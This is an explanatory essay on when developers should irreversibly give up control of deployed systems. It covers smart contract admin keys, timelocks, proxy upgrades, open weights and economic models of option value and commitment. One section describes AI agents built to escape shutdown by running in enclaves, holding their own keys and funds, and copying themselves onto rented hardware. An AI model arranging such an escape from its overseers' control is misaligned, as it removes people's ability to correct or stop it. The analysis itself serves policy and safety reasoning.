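# When developers should irreversibly give up the ability to intervene in deployed systems

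## What it means to give up the ability to intervene

Developers keep some control over most software after they release it. A bank can patch its app overnight, and a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can block a user, swap the model or turn the service off. A power to intervene is a developer's ability to change, pause, roll back, recall or shut down a system already in use. Relinquishment means deliberately and irreversibly giving up such a power.

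The practice is most common in blockchain software, where developers sometimes destroy their access to financial programs that hold other people's money. AI developers take a similar step when they publish a model for anyone to download, and a few projects have launched AI agents meant to run beyond their makers' control. Most of the evidence on how giving up control turns out comes from blockchain software, because blockchains publicly record when developers do it.

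### The technology in plain words

A blockchain is a ledger that thousands of independent computers copy and check, so no single operator can edit it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain. It holds assets and pays them out according to the rules in its code. Marino and Juels (2026) note in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that not even the creator can alter the code after deployment.

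*Upgradeability Is a Bug*, an essay from the smart contract auditing firm ConsenSys Diligence, uses a hypothetical investment to explain the appeal of giving up the ability to intervene. A stranger offers two ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) tomorrow for one ether today, an offer nobody should accept. But if the stranger first puts one ether into a contract whose code pays the investor back with that extra ether after 24 hours, the investor can read the code and accept without trusting the stranger.

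Nobody can repair code that can't be changed, so developers got round the restriction by splitting the program in two. Users deal with a proxy, which stores the balances and the address of a second contract containing the working code. The proxy forwards every request to that contract. To upgrade, the developer deploys new working code and changes the address in the proxy. As the ethereum.org guide *Upgrading smart contracts* points out, the code at any given address still never changes; the upgrade only changes which code runs. This makes the deal unsafe for the investor in the toy example, because the stranger now has 24 hours in which to switch to code that takes the money.

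Whoever can change that address holds the admin key, a cryptographic key that lets its holder change, pause or drain the contract. The simplest arrangement is one person with one key. In a survey of upgrade methods from around 2020, Santiago Palladino, then lead developer at the security firm OpenZeppelin, considered this acceptable only during development. A safer option is a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of key holders sign, say two of three project leads. With a timelock, the key holders propose a change in public, and nobody can carry it out until a fixed time has passed. Users who dislike the change can withdraw in the meantime, and the time they have to do so is called the exit window. If the toy contract had a 48-hour timelock, someone who invested just before the announcement could still leave with a day to spare.

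An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. A model has open weights if anyone can download them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes open weights from open source, since most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private. The weights alone are enough for anyone to run the model privately, train it further, and remove its safeguards.

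A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a walled-off region of a processor. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), its main properties include memory that the machine's own operating system cannot read and a way for outsiders to verify which code it started with. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act, such as by sending payments or posting online. An agent running inside an enclave can generate cryptographic keys that nobody else ever sees.

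### The separate powers

"Control" covers several abilities, and a developer can hold some without the others.

- Observing: seeing how people use the system. It is not an intervention in itself, but a developer who cannot see trouble will seldom intervene in time.
- Pausing: freezing the system and later resuming it. The operators of the dollar token USDC can halt all transfers while every balance stays as it was.
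- Changing: replacing the code, retraining the model, or adjusting a setting such as a fee.
- Rolling back: returning to an earlier version or undoing what has happened. The owner of a proxy can point it back at old code but cannot reverse payments already made.
- Recalling: taking back copies that other people hold.
- Shutting down: ending operation for good. The administrators of a well-built financial contract can do this and still let users take their assets out.

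Smart contract developers can give up their powers to intervene one at a time. OpenZeppelin's *Access Control*, the manual for a widely used library of contract code, shows how to attach each power to a separate role, so that one account may create new tokens and another may ban users. Once no account has the token-creating role, no one can use that function, but the rest of the contract still works. However, every role has an administrator who can grant it again, so a developer who drops the role but stays its administrator can take it back.

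Developers can also keep part of the power to change a system and give up the rest. The owner of the toy contract could keep only the right to raise the payout, which no investor would mind. Compound, a lending system, has a replaceable module that calculates interest rates, so its administrators can improve the calculation without changing anything else. But a retained power that looks minor needs as much scrutiny as a large one. Palladino warns that a malicious rate module could halt the system or charge one account an arbitrarily high rate.

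Keeping one power can also defeat the limits on another. A timelock protects users only if they can leave before an unwelcome change takes effect, and an administrator who has kept the power to pause can freeze withdrawals until then. Palladino proposes an escape hatch that lets users withdraw even during a pause, along with a limit of hours or days on the pause itself.

AI developers have less choice about which controls to give up. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how a company that hosts a model can let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) and still monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. Publishing the weights ends all three controls at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the controls a developer loses as gating access, monitoring use and rolling back a release.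 Many safety procedures written for hosted models depend on all of these.

### Delegation, accident and promises

A developer who delegates a power transfers it to someone else without eliminating it. If the developer hands the admin key to a multisig of outside experts, or to a vote of token holders, the contract remains as changeable as before, but different people control the changes. If the developer's own staff hold enough of the multisig's keys, the developer has given up almost no control.

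Developers can also lose powers by accident. They can transfer ownership of a contract to a mistyped address that nobody controls, so OpenZeppelin offers a version of its ownership code that requires the new owner to accept before the transfer takes effect. In one common proxy design, the upgrade function is part of the replaceable code, and if a new version omits it, the developers can't upgrade the contract again. If thieves copied a company's private model weights, the company couldn't recall the copies. These losses can affect a system in the same way as deliberately giving up control, but the developers haven't weighed the consequences or prepared for them.

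Promising not to use a power is the weakest of these arrangements, and outsiders can easily mistake it for giving up the power. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) reports that of 1,660 proxy contracts in earlier datasets, 1,523 had never had an upgrade. That record would look the same whether the owners had promised not to make upgrades, had seen no need for one, or had destroyed the key needed to make one. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* raises the same problem for AI agents, because as long as the creator still has the agent's passwords and keys, observers cannot verify that no human is making the decisions. Once an agent has sealed its own keys in an enclave, its independence is, in the terms of *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a property of the infrastructure rather than a policy someone chose.

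The difference matters to courts and regulators as well as to users. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) distinguishes an "accountability gap", where nobody can identify a responsible party, from an "incapacitation gap", where the developer is known but cannot alter the system. Giving up the ability to intervene creates an incapacitation gap, while anonymity creates an accountability gap, and a developer can do either without the other.

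### Four steps compared

Four acts of relinquishment recur in blockchain software and AI. They differ a good deal in how final they are.

| Step | What the developer loses | What remains | Irreversible in fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renouncing admin keys | Every function reserved for the key holder, which may include upgrading, pausing and creating tokens | Watching the public ledger; publishing a new contract and asking users to move | Yes, if no other account holds the same powers or can grant them again |
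| Timelocking upgrades | Acting at once or without notice | Any change, after the delay; an immediate pause, if the developer kept one | Only if nobody can shorten the delay or move the contract out from under the timelock |
| Releasing weights | Seeing who uses the model, refusing access, forcing a fix, recalling copies | Publishing a successor; asking hosting sites to remove the files | Yes, once others have copies |
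| Launching an agent without an off switch | Stopping the agent, altering it, reading its state, signing in its place | Warning others; asking suppliers and exchanges to cut it off | Only if the operators of its hardware, model and accounts cannot stop it either |

The first row depends on checking every way the power could be regained, including through the role administrators described above. If a contract has no owner, its developer's only honest remedy is to publish a better one, while the old contract keeps running for anyone who stays. The only other option requires the consent of the whole network. In 2016, halting a single contract, The DAO, took a contested change to Ethereum itself.

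Timelocks are the easiest to overrate. In OpenZeppelin's standard version, the minimum delay can be changed, though only through the timelock itself. If the delay is 30 days, the key holders can propose cutting it to one hour, wait out the 30 days, and then make later changes with only an hour's notice. They can also use the timelock to transfer control of the contract to an ordinary account with no delay. An adjustable timelock therefore commits the developer to giving the full notice only once, which is useful but doesn't permanently give up the ability to intervene.

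Releasing a model's weights is irreversible because people can copy them. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but motivated people can still find a copy that someone stored or posted elsewhere. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model at any later date but can't undo that decision.

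The claim that nobody can switch an agent off needs the most checking. *VET Your Agent* (2025) found that autonomous agents were mostly autonomous in name only, since whoever ran the host machine could still override or impersonate them. To remove the last off switch, a developer has to put several things out of reach at once. Hu and Rong describe the extreme case, an agent that runs in an enclave on computing power rented from an open market, holds its own money, and has its rules in an unchangeable contract. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) makes a more cautious claim about agents that can pay for themselves and copy themselves onto new machines, calling shutdown by any single actor "practically difficult". Several actors together might manage it. Marino and Juels note that outsiders can sometimes still apply pressure at the exchanges where cryptocurrency is converted to ordinary money, although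 there are ways around those controls too.

### Why developers do it, and when it is too early

Developers' motives for giving up control are mostly practical. If a developer cannot change a smart contract, users don't have to trust the developer, and nobody can force the developer to change it. Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made the case for this protection in *Control as Liability* (2019), after a decade of tightening regulation. *Liability with no control*, in the Canadian legal outlet National Magazine, quotes his central claim that control over users' data and possessions is "rapidly moving from an asset to a liability". Giving up control also protects against theft. OpenZeppelin's *Upgrading a contract via a multisig* warns that an attacker who obtains the upgrade account can change every upgradeable contract in a project, a risk that destroying the account's key removes. For model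 weights, the main motive is wider access. People can adapt a downloaded model to their own language or trade, study it, and run it without sending private data to anyone.

A developer with good motives can still give up the power to intervene too early. Doing so is premature if the evidence available at the time does not justify it, whether or not harm follows. Suppose one team deletes its admin key on launch day, with no outside review, and the contract runs for ten years without trouble. A second team commissions several reviews, operates its contract for two years with growing sums in it, and then deletes the key. A month later, an attacker exploits a kind of flaw that no reviewer at the time knew to look for. The first team acted prematurely but was lucky, while the second probably did not act prematurely, even though its users lost their money.

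Judging by outcome would misjudge both teams. It would also distort the record, because people investigate losses but not lucky escapes. The available evidence has to include whatever the developer could have found out with reasonable effort. Otherwise a team could excuse itself by skipping the test that would have revealed the problem. The evidence also has to include foreseeable changes. People who download a model this year will still have it when better tools for removing its safeguards appear, so the developer has to consider those tools as well as today's.

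## Deciding whether an irreversible step is worth taking

A developer can delete an admin key later but can't restore a deleted one, which is a reason to wait. But while the developer waits, some users will stay away or deposit less because someone could still change the terms on them. Long before blockchains existed, economists studied the value of waiting in work on land use and the value of binding oneself in work on bargaining and government policy.

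### Option value: the case for waiting

The case for waiting goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and to a paper by Claude Henry from the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a tract of land that its owner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is irreversible. In the first period the owner doesn't know which use will be better in the second, but finds out when the second period begins. The owner can then choose the better use only if the land is still undeveloped.

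Suppose preserved land yields a second-period benefit of B(0) and developed land yields B(1). An owner who waits for more information before choosing can expect E[max(B(0), B(1))], the average of whichever outcome proves better. An analyst who overlooks the coming information will value waiting at only max(E[B(0)], E[B(1)]), the expected benefit of the use that looks better on average. This is never more than the first value, and the difference between them is the option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used the smaller number.

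As an OECD chapter on the subject explains, the argument for waiting requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more before taking it. It does not depend on a dislike of risk.

### A two-year example

Suppose a contract will run for two years. Its use is worth 10 a year if the developer gives up control and 7 if they keep it, because some users only trust code that nobody can change. There is a 10% chance that a serious flaw appears in year one. If one does, there is a 50% chance of another in year two. Otherwise year two is safe, so the initial chance of a flaw in year two is 5%. A flaw causes a loss of 10 if someone can fix it and 100 if nobody can.

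| Plan | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renounce now | 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0 | 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 5 |
| Keep control throughout | 7 − 0.1 × 10 = 6 | 7 − 0.05 × 10 = 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Renounce after year one regardless | 7 − 0.1 × 10 = 6 | 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 11 |
| Renounce after year one only if no flaw appeared | 7 − 0.1 × 10 = 6 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (7 − 0.5 × 10) = 9.2 | 15.2 |

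The best plan is worth 2.7 more than keeping control throughout, and this difference is the option value. Fisher's formula gives the same figure from the second year alone. In that year, acting on the evidence is worth 9.2 to a developer, which is 2.7 more than the 6.5 from the better of the two choices fixed in advance.

A developer who gives up the ability to intervene after a year, regardless of what happens in that year, does worse than one who never gives it up. The first developer accepts the drawbacks of waiting but ignores what the year revealed. A roadmap that sets an unconditional date for deleting the keys has this defect.

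With a loss of 100, even an analyst who ignored learning would advise against renouncing now. Learning can change the decision when the loss is smaller. If an unfixable flaw causes a loss of 36, renouncing now yields 20 − 0.15 × 36 = 14.6, which is better than keeping control (12.5) or renouncing after a year regardless (14.2). A developer who compares only those three plans will delete the key on launch day. Waiting for the evidence still yields 15.2, since it never exposes users to a flaw that nobody can fix. If the loss is below 32, renouncing immediately is better than waiting, despite the option value of waiting.

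The example assumes that one clean year proves the code sound, which is its most generous assumption. Let q be the chance of a flaw in year two after a clean year one. Renouncing then yields 10 − 100q and keeping control yields 7 − 10q, so renouncing is better only if q is below about 3.3%. In general, the yearly gain from greater use has to exceed the chance of a flaw multiplied by the extra damage the flaw does when nobody can repair it. If the contract held little money during the clean year, q may still be well above that limit, because attackers had little reason to look for flaws.

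### When waiting gains nothing

A developer who waits without learning loses use in the meantime and gains nothing in return. This happens when a team commissions no further reviews, or when its remaining doubts are about events that more observation won't settle. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier work that a sequence of decisions counts as an option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime and a real decision at the end. A team that promises to give up its keys "eventually" but never sets a date to review the question does not meet these conditions.

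The decision also depends on how people learn about the technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting, which happens as time passes, from learning by doing, which happens as the technology spreads. In their model, nobody can scale the technology back down, so learning by doing risks locking in a dangerous technology, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. They find that the safest policy for regulating a firm with private knowledge and its own interests is a cap on how fast the technology may grow, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) also find that gradual adoption is best when society learns about the risks over time.

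Gans (2025) draws a less cautious conclusion in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. If regulators discover harms only through real use, delaying use also delays the discovery, which generally favours faster adoption. In the working paper of the same title, the case for faster adoption is stronger when adoption is reversible. For a developer, this argument supports wide use but only sometimes supports giving up control. Many people can use a smart contract while its developer still holds the key that controls it, and they will expose most of its flaws. They won't expose behaviour that begins only when control ends, such as what strangers do to a model once they can retrain it privately.

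Economists also disagree about how general the result is. Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved it for all-or-nothing choices, such as deleting a key. For choices of degree, such as how much to invest, later papers found cases where someone who expects to learn more should commit more now. For example, a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product, and hires workers afterwards, may want extra machines, depending on how easily workers can replace them. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that many of the supposed exceptions rest on too narrow a definition of flexibility, and that the genuine ones are probably rare in practice. The dispute is relevant to choosing the size of a deposit cap or the length of a timelock, but it gives no reason to delete a key sooner.

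### Credible commitment: the case for binding oneself

In the example, renouncing control raised the value of use from 7 to 10. The theory of commitment explains how such a gain can arise. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000, which the seller knows. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The seller therefore does best to accept $16,000, and the buyer gains by having given up the option of paying more.

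In Schelling's example, a house buyer bets a third party that he won't pay more than a set price. The bet helps him bargain only if the seller can see it and the buyer can't get out of it. Otherwise, Schelling writes, it is "a needless surrender of flexibility". A developer who deletes a key in a way that users cannot check makes the same mistake, giving up the means of repair without gaining trust. Schelling also points out that the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. Similarly, a smart contract may have a forgotten administrator who can restore the deleted power. And if the buyer and seller bind themselves to incompatible terms, there is no sale. An immutable contract runs a similar risk when it depends on something outside it, such as a price feed whose operator later changes the format.

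Schelling's buyer and seller are dividing a fixed sum, whereas developers and users mostly want the same thing. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, show that commitment can help even when interests mostly align. Their simplest example is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, but once houses stand, its best choice is to build dams to protect them. People foresee this and build. The government ends up with houses in the flood plain and has to pay for dams, even though it made the best choice at each step. A law against building there would have prevented both the houses and the spending on dams.

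Once users have made deposits, a well-meaning developer may likewise see good reason to change the terms, perhaps by raising a fee to pay for security work. Users who expect such changes deposit less from the start, so the project is smaller than it would have been under fixed terms. According to Kydland and Prescott, deciding case by case does no harm if people's early choices don't depend on what they expect later, or if those choices don't affect the outcome. A developer can therefore test the premise by asking whether users would act differently if it gave up the power to change the terms. If they wouldn't, the 10 in the example drops to 7, and renouncing that power isn't worthwhile, however unlikely a flaw is.

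Two later models narrow down who gains from surrendering control. Reuter (2024), in *Platform Precommitment via Decentralization*, compares an entrepreneur who runs a platform through an ordinary company with one who builds it on a blockchain and gives up control. Giving up control is more profitable, and leaves nobody worse off, if and only if users' lock-in exceeds a threshold. That makes sense because users who can leave freely are already protected against a bad change. Sockin and Xiong (2023), in *Decentralization through Tokenization*, find that handing control to users through tokens stops a platform from exploiting them, but also removes an owner with a reason to subsidise growth. In their model, giving up control suits platforms with weak prospects better than those with strong ones.

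The commitment argument supports unchangeable code less than it seems to. Kydland and Prescott set uncertainty aside, and note that a policy can be conditional on events everyone can observe. Users benefit from a developer being bound by a rule, and that rule could permit the repair of a proven flaw while forbidding every other change. The hard part is defining "proven flaw" in a way that a program can check.

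### The unilateralist's curse: when several developers can act

So far only one developer has had the power to act, but sometimes several organisations have similar AI models and any one of them can publish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such a group will act too often even if every member cares only about the common good. Each member estimates the value of acting, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic member decides for the group.

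If the true value is V, the errors are independent, and F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, then the chance that at least one of N members wrongly acts is 1 − F(−V)^N. Suppose that publishing would do one unit of net harm and that errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. A single laboratory would wrongly publish about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does rises to about 50% with four laboratories and 82% with ten, even if none of them is reckless or biased.

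A developer who recognises the situation can correct for it without talking to anyone, by estimating the value of publishing on the assumption that every other developer considered it and declined. In one version of the model, a lone developer would publish if the estimated benefit were above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two developers and 1 with four. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest pooling information, taking a majority vote, or deferring to an existing institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety together, and they kept to the pause until the Asilomar conference the following February.

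The unilateralist's curse has little bearing on most admin keys, because outsiders can't renounce control of someone else's contract. It can arise inside a team if each of three founders holds a copy of the same key, since any one of them could renounce control alone. A multisig that requires more than one founder to sign prevents this. The opposite problem arises when any one member can block an action, so that the most pessimistic member decides, as on a council that needs every member's signature for an emergency repair.

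Critics doubt that the curse does much harm in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much progress came from people who defied the majority. Bostrom and colleagues respond that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little excess boldness helped. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the theory but thinks institutions usually contain the problem. He argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later stages exist to catch the dangers. He expects the curse to matter most for rare catastrophes, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. Irreversible releases deserve extra caution because, unlike the drug in his example, they have no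 such later stages.

Restraint by one developer may also achieve little if others soon provide a substitute. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for open weights. If members of a group find substitutes at a rate λ, the share still without one after t years is e^(−λt), and only that share gains from a release. With his illustrative rates, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute after a year, so a release then would help defenders more. If the rates were reversed, it would help attackers more. Casual misusers with no other source gain almost the full benefit in either case. Commey also includes a one-time penalty for irreversibility. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, each of his four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, was best in at least one. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases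 when he kept the assumptions within narrow ranges and 32.3% when he widened them. The model is more useful for identifying what to measure than for choosing a policy.

### How reliable the code has to be: Buterin's model

Option value shows that a developer should wait for evidence, but not how good the evidence must be. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, worked out an answer for rollups. A rollup is a blockchain that settles on another one, such as Ethereum, and relies on a proof system to show that its results are correct. A bug in the proof system could let an attacker take all the users' assets. A group of key holders, called a security council, can override the proof system in an emergency, but the council could also fail. Buterin compares three arrangements, which correspond to the numbered stages that rollups pass through as they mature, to find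 the one least likely to fail.

He assumes that each council member has a 10% chance of "breaking", independently of the others. A broken member signs what is wrong and refuses to sign what is right. The chance that exactly i of n members break is C(n, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(n−i), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of n.

Under full council control, any four of the seven members can decide anything, and the proof system is only advisory. The rollup therefore fails if at least four members break. If each member independently has a 10% chance of breaking, the probability of failure is 0.2728%, however good or bad the code is.

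Under a limited override, six of eight members must agree to overrule the proof system. There are two ways to fail. Six or more members may break and force a false result by themselves, which has a probability of 0.00002341. Or the proof system may fail, with probability p, while three or more members are broken, leaving at most five sound members when six are needed. The chance of three or more broken members is 0.03809. The total is 0.00002341 + 0.03809p. (This counts twice the case where the proof system fails and six members break, but the error is negligible.)

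With no override, the rollup fails whenever the proof system does, so the probability is simply p.

If p is the chance that the proof system fails, the limited override beats full control when 0.00002341 + 0.03809p is less than 0.002728, which means p is below about 7.1%. Having no override beats the limited override when p is less than 0.00002341 + 0.03809p, which means p is below 0.00002341 / 0.96191, or about 0.0024%. So the limited override is best when p is between about 0.0024% and 7.1%, and giving it up is best only when p is less than about one in 41,000.

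| Chance the proof system fails | Full council control | Limited override | No override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.273% | 0.383% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.273% | 0.040% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.273% | 0.006% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.273% | 0.0027% | 0.01% |
| 0.001% | 0.273% | 0.0024% | 0.001% |

Buterin concludes that full council control is almost never justified, even at launch, and that moving to no override too quickly is a mistake, especially if doing so takes effort away from hardening the proof system.

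The lower threshold is much less reliable than the upper one, as Buterin's caveat about independence suggests. Council members may collude, face the same court order or be compromised by the same hack. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the whole council fails together. The limited override then fails with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × (0.00002341 + 0.03809p), and the threshold below which having no override is better rises from 0.0024% to about 0.106%, little more than the chance of a shared failure. The upper threshold stays at 7.1%, because a shared failure affects both kinds of council equally. A team should therefore give up the override when it believes that the proof system is less likely to fail than the whole council is to fail together.

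The assumed 10% probability that each member breaks matters almost as much. If failures are independent, the lower threshold drops to about 0.00004% when that probability is 5% and is about 0.15% when it is 20%. Nobody knows these rates to within a factor of two, and it is doubtful that anyone can demonstrate a software failure rate as low as the model requires.

Buterin also counts every failure as equally bad. If six corrupt members steal the deposits, investigators know whom to pursue, while an anonymous attacker who exploits the proof system may keep everything. If theft by the council cost users a tenth as much, the threshold of 0.0024% would fall to 0.00024%. A council that merely refuses to sign does a different kind of damage. The model also minimises only the chance of failure, so it leaves out the extra use that a rollup might attract by having no override, which was the only benefit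 of renouncing in the two-year example.

The probabilities also don't refer to any particular period, yet a team that gives up its override accepts the risk for as long as the rollup runs. And p should fall as the code survives attacks and rise whenever someone changes it. Daniel Wang, founder of the Loopring Foundation, had proposed a "BattleTested" label for rollups whose current code had been live for over six months and had consistently secured more than $100 million, according to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin highlights risk of weak proof systems in Ethereum Layer-2 rollout*. Buterin made his calculation partly in response. Such a label would supply the missing evidence on p, though six months without a theft is far from enough to establish odds of one in 41,000.

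Recovery can also change the result. Critics of the limited override worry that six people may not sign in time to stop an attack. Buterin would let any single member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks, which gives the rest time to act without giving anyone the power to steal. He also favours using several independent proof systems. *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* describes a design with three, two of which must agree. This could make p very small. Even at the last stage, the council keeps the narrow job of breaking ties when the systems contradict each other.

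### Whether a long delay would do instead

Before choosing a date to give up control, a developer should ask whether to do it at all. A timelock that nobody can shorten might win most of the users' trust while still allowing repairs. Rollups offer a precedent. *The Stages Framework*, which the monitoring site L2BEAT uses to grade them, allows upgrades even at its top grade if users have at least 30 days to leave first. Operators may fix a bug immediately if the blockchain itself can detect it, for instance when two valid proofs contradict each other. L2BEAT stresses that the grades measure decentralisation, not security, and that a team could easily deploy a very unsafe project with the top grade.

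In the two-year example, suppose that a fixed 30-day delay raises the value of use from 7 to 9.7, nine-tenths of the gain from renouncing, and that a flaw costs 50 because the repair comes late. After a clean first year, the delay yields 9.7 − 50q and renouncing yields 10 − 100q. Renouncing is better only if q is below 0.6%, compared with 3.3% when the alternative was unrestricted control. If the delay wins only half of the extra use, the limit rises to 3%. A developer therefore needs to know how much trust a delay earns, and can ask large depositors directly.

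The other doubtful figure is the 50. A thief who finds a flaw may need only a few seconds, and a repair that waits in public for 30 days lets every other thief see where to look. If the repair always comes too late, the loss from a flaw is 100 with or without the delay, and the power to upgrade deters some users without protecting anyone. Against such a thief, a delay helps only when combined with something faster, such as Buterin's brake on withdrawals or L2BEAT's exception for bugs the blockchain can detect. The brake has to be shorter than the notice period, or users could not leave in time. For slower problems, such as an outside service that will close in six months, the delay alone is enough.

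Delaying changes doesn't remove every reason to give up control permanently. A delay does little for users who can't leave in time, perhaps because their money is locked up for a year or held by another unchangeable contract. Reuter's result suggests that giving up control is worth most when users are locked in this way. A delay also doesn't protect the developer from coercion, because a government can order a change and wait 30 days. If either problem is a project's main worry, there is a case for deleting the key, provided the code is good enough. A delay is usually the better choice for a project that mainly wants to reassure people who are free to leave.

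Publishing model weights offers no such compromise, because a delay before the release does nothing to keep repair possible afterwards.

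## Renouncing admin keys and checking that they are gone

Deleting an admin key takes one transaction, but most of the work comes before that. A developer often has several ways to exercise the same power, and removing only one does not protect users. A team should list every privileged function and who can call it, trace the powers held in other contracts, and decide which to drop, keep or narrow. It should then rehearse the change, carry it out, and give outsiders what they need to check it.

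### The control inventory

A privileged function is one that only certain accounts can call. *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk*, a June 2025 guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, uses the example of a lending system, which usually has privileged functions for adding and removing assets, setting risk limits and interest rates, choosing price sources, collecting fees, pausing, and upgrading the code.

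*Definition and Detection of Centralization Defects in Smart Contracts* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general list of six defects, drawn from problems that developers and auditors had raised. Of the 597 posts collected from a question-and-answer site and 117 audit reports, 139 posts and 49 reports concerned contract code, and the list is based on those. In four of the defects, a single key can create tokens, change critical settings, upgrade a proxy or destroy the contract. The other two are management functions that take effect without a delay and reliance on the output of one outside contract. Control of even one setting can do a lot of damage, because an owner who can set a transfer fee to any value can set it to 100% and receive everything that users send each other.

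The table combines the two lists and adds what happens once nobody holds the power.

| Power | Where to look for it | If nobody holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrading code | The proxy's admin, the working code, or a contract shared by many proxies | Bugs stay, and users have to move to a new contract |
| Creating tokens | The owner, a minter role, or another contract with that role | Supply follows whatever rule is in the code |
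| Pausing | The owner or a pauser role | No emergency stop; a contract paused at that moment stays paused |
| Changing fees, limits or rates | Any function that overwrites a setting | The last values are permanent |
| Choosing a price feed | A setting in the contract, and the feed's own administrators | Nobody can replace a feed that closes |
| Adding or removing assets | The owner or an operations role | A failing asset stays on the list |
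| Collecting fees | The owner or a treasury account | Fees may build up where nobody can spend them |
| Granting roles | The administrator of each role | Empty roles stay empty |

For each power, the team records which account can use it and what that account is. If the account is another contract, such as a multisig or a timelock, the team lists who controls that contract, and repeats this until it reaches people's keys or code that nobody can change. Stopping early is risky. For example, the account that deploys OpenZeppelin's standard timelock gets administrative rights over it by default, so even if a contract is "owned by a timelock", one person may still be able to appoint the key holders.

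### Tracing the upgrade power and outside dependencies

The upgrade power is the hardest to trace because its location depends on the type of proxy. A transparent proxy has its own admin, who may be unrelated to the owner named in the working code. In a UUPS proxy, the design that OpenZeppelin now favours, the upgrade function is part of the working code. Beacon proxies look up their working code in a shared contract, the beacon, and whoever controls it can upgrade them all at once.

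A widely used standard reserves a fixed place in a proxy's storage for the admin's address so that anyone can look it up, but an empty admin slot is no evidence that the upgrade power is gone. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* checked 42,057 upgradeable contracts that follow this standard on Ethereum and BSC, a similar blockchain, and found that 19,619 had left the slot unset. Often the developers had given the upgrade power to the contract's ordinary owner instead. Leaving the slot unset isn't always careless, since a UUPS proxy doesn't need it.

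Block explorers, the websites where most people inspect contracts, are not reliable for this either. Of 83,085 contracts that had changed their code, the main explorers failed to recognise 64,273 as upgraded. For another 319, they displayed the wrong code. In one such contract, the developers had put one address in the standard place and the address of the real code elsewhere. A comment in the code suggests they did this to help the explorer display the contract's functions, but anyone relying on the explorer would have read code that never ran.

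Developers seldom make up for this by publishing the addresses of their working code. Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues (2025) found in *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* that 297 of 307 applications that used proxies had not published some or all of these addresses.

The inventory also has to cover contracts that the team doesn't own. *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* (2023) describes a scam token, Elongate Deluxe, that calls a second contract, which contains the malicious code and has no published source. Dependencies can also fail without malice. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* counted 3,923 cases in which an upgrade removed a function that other contracts might have been calling. An immutable contract that needs the missing function may become permanently useless, because its developers can't update it. An incompatibility of this kind froze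 about $110 million in the lending system Aave for a week in 2023.

### What renounceOwnership removes

Many contracts get their ownership code from OpenZeppelin's library. The developer marks certain functions "onlyOwner", and calls to those functions fail unless they come from the address stored as the owner. Only the owner can call the renounceOwnership function, which replaces the stored address with the zero address, for which nobody has a key, and records the change in the public log. After that, every call to an onlyOwner function fails.

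The call changes nothing else. Fees and limits stay as they were, accounts with separate roles keep them, and other contracts in the system keep their owners. Its effect on upgrades depends on the proxy. If a UUPS contract reserves its upgrade function for the owner, renouncing ownership also ends upgrades. A transparent proxy keeps its admin, which is often a small contract with its own owner, and the team has to renounce that ownership separately.

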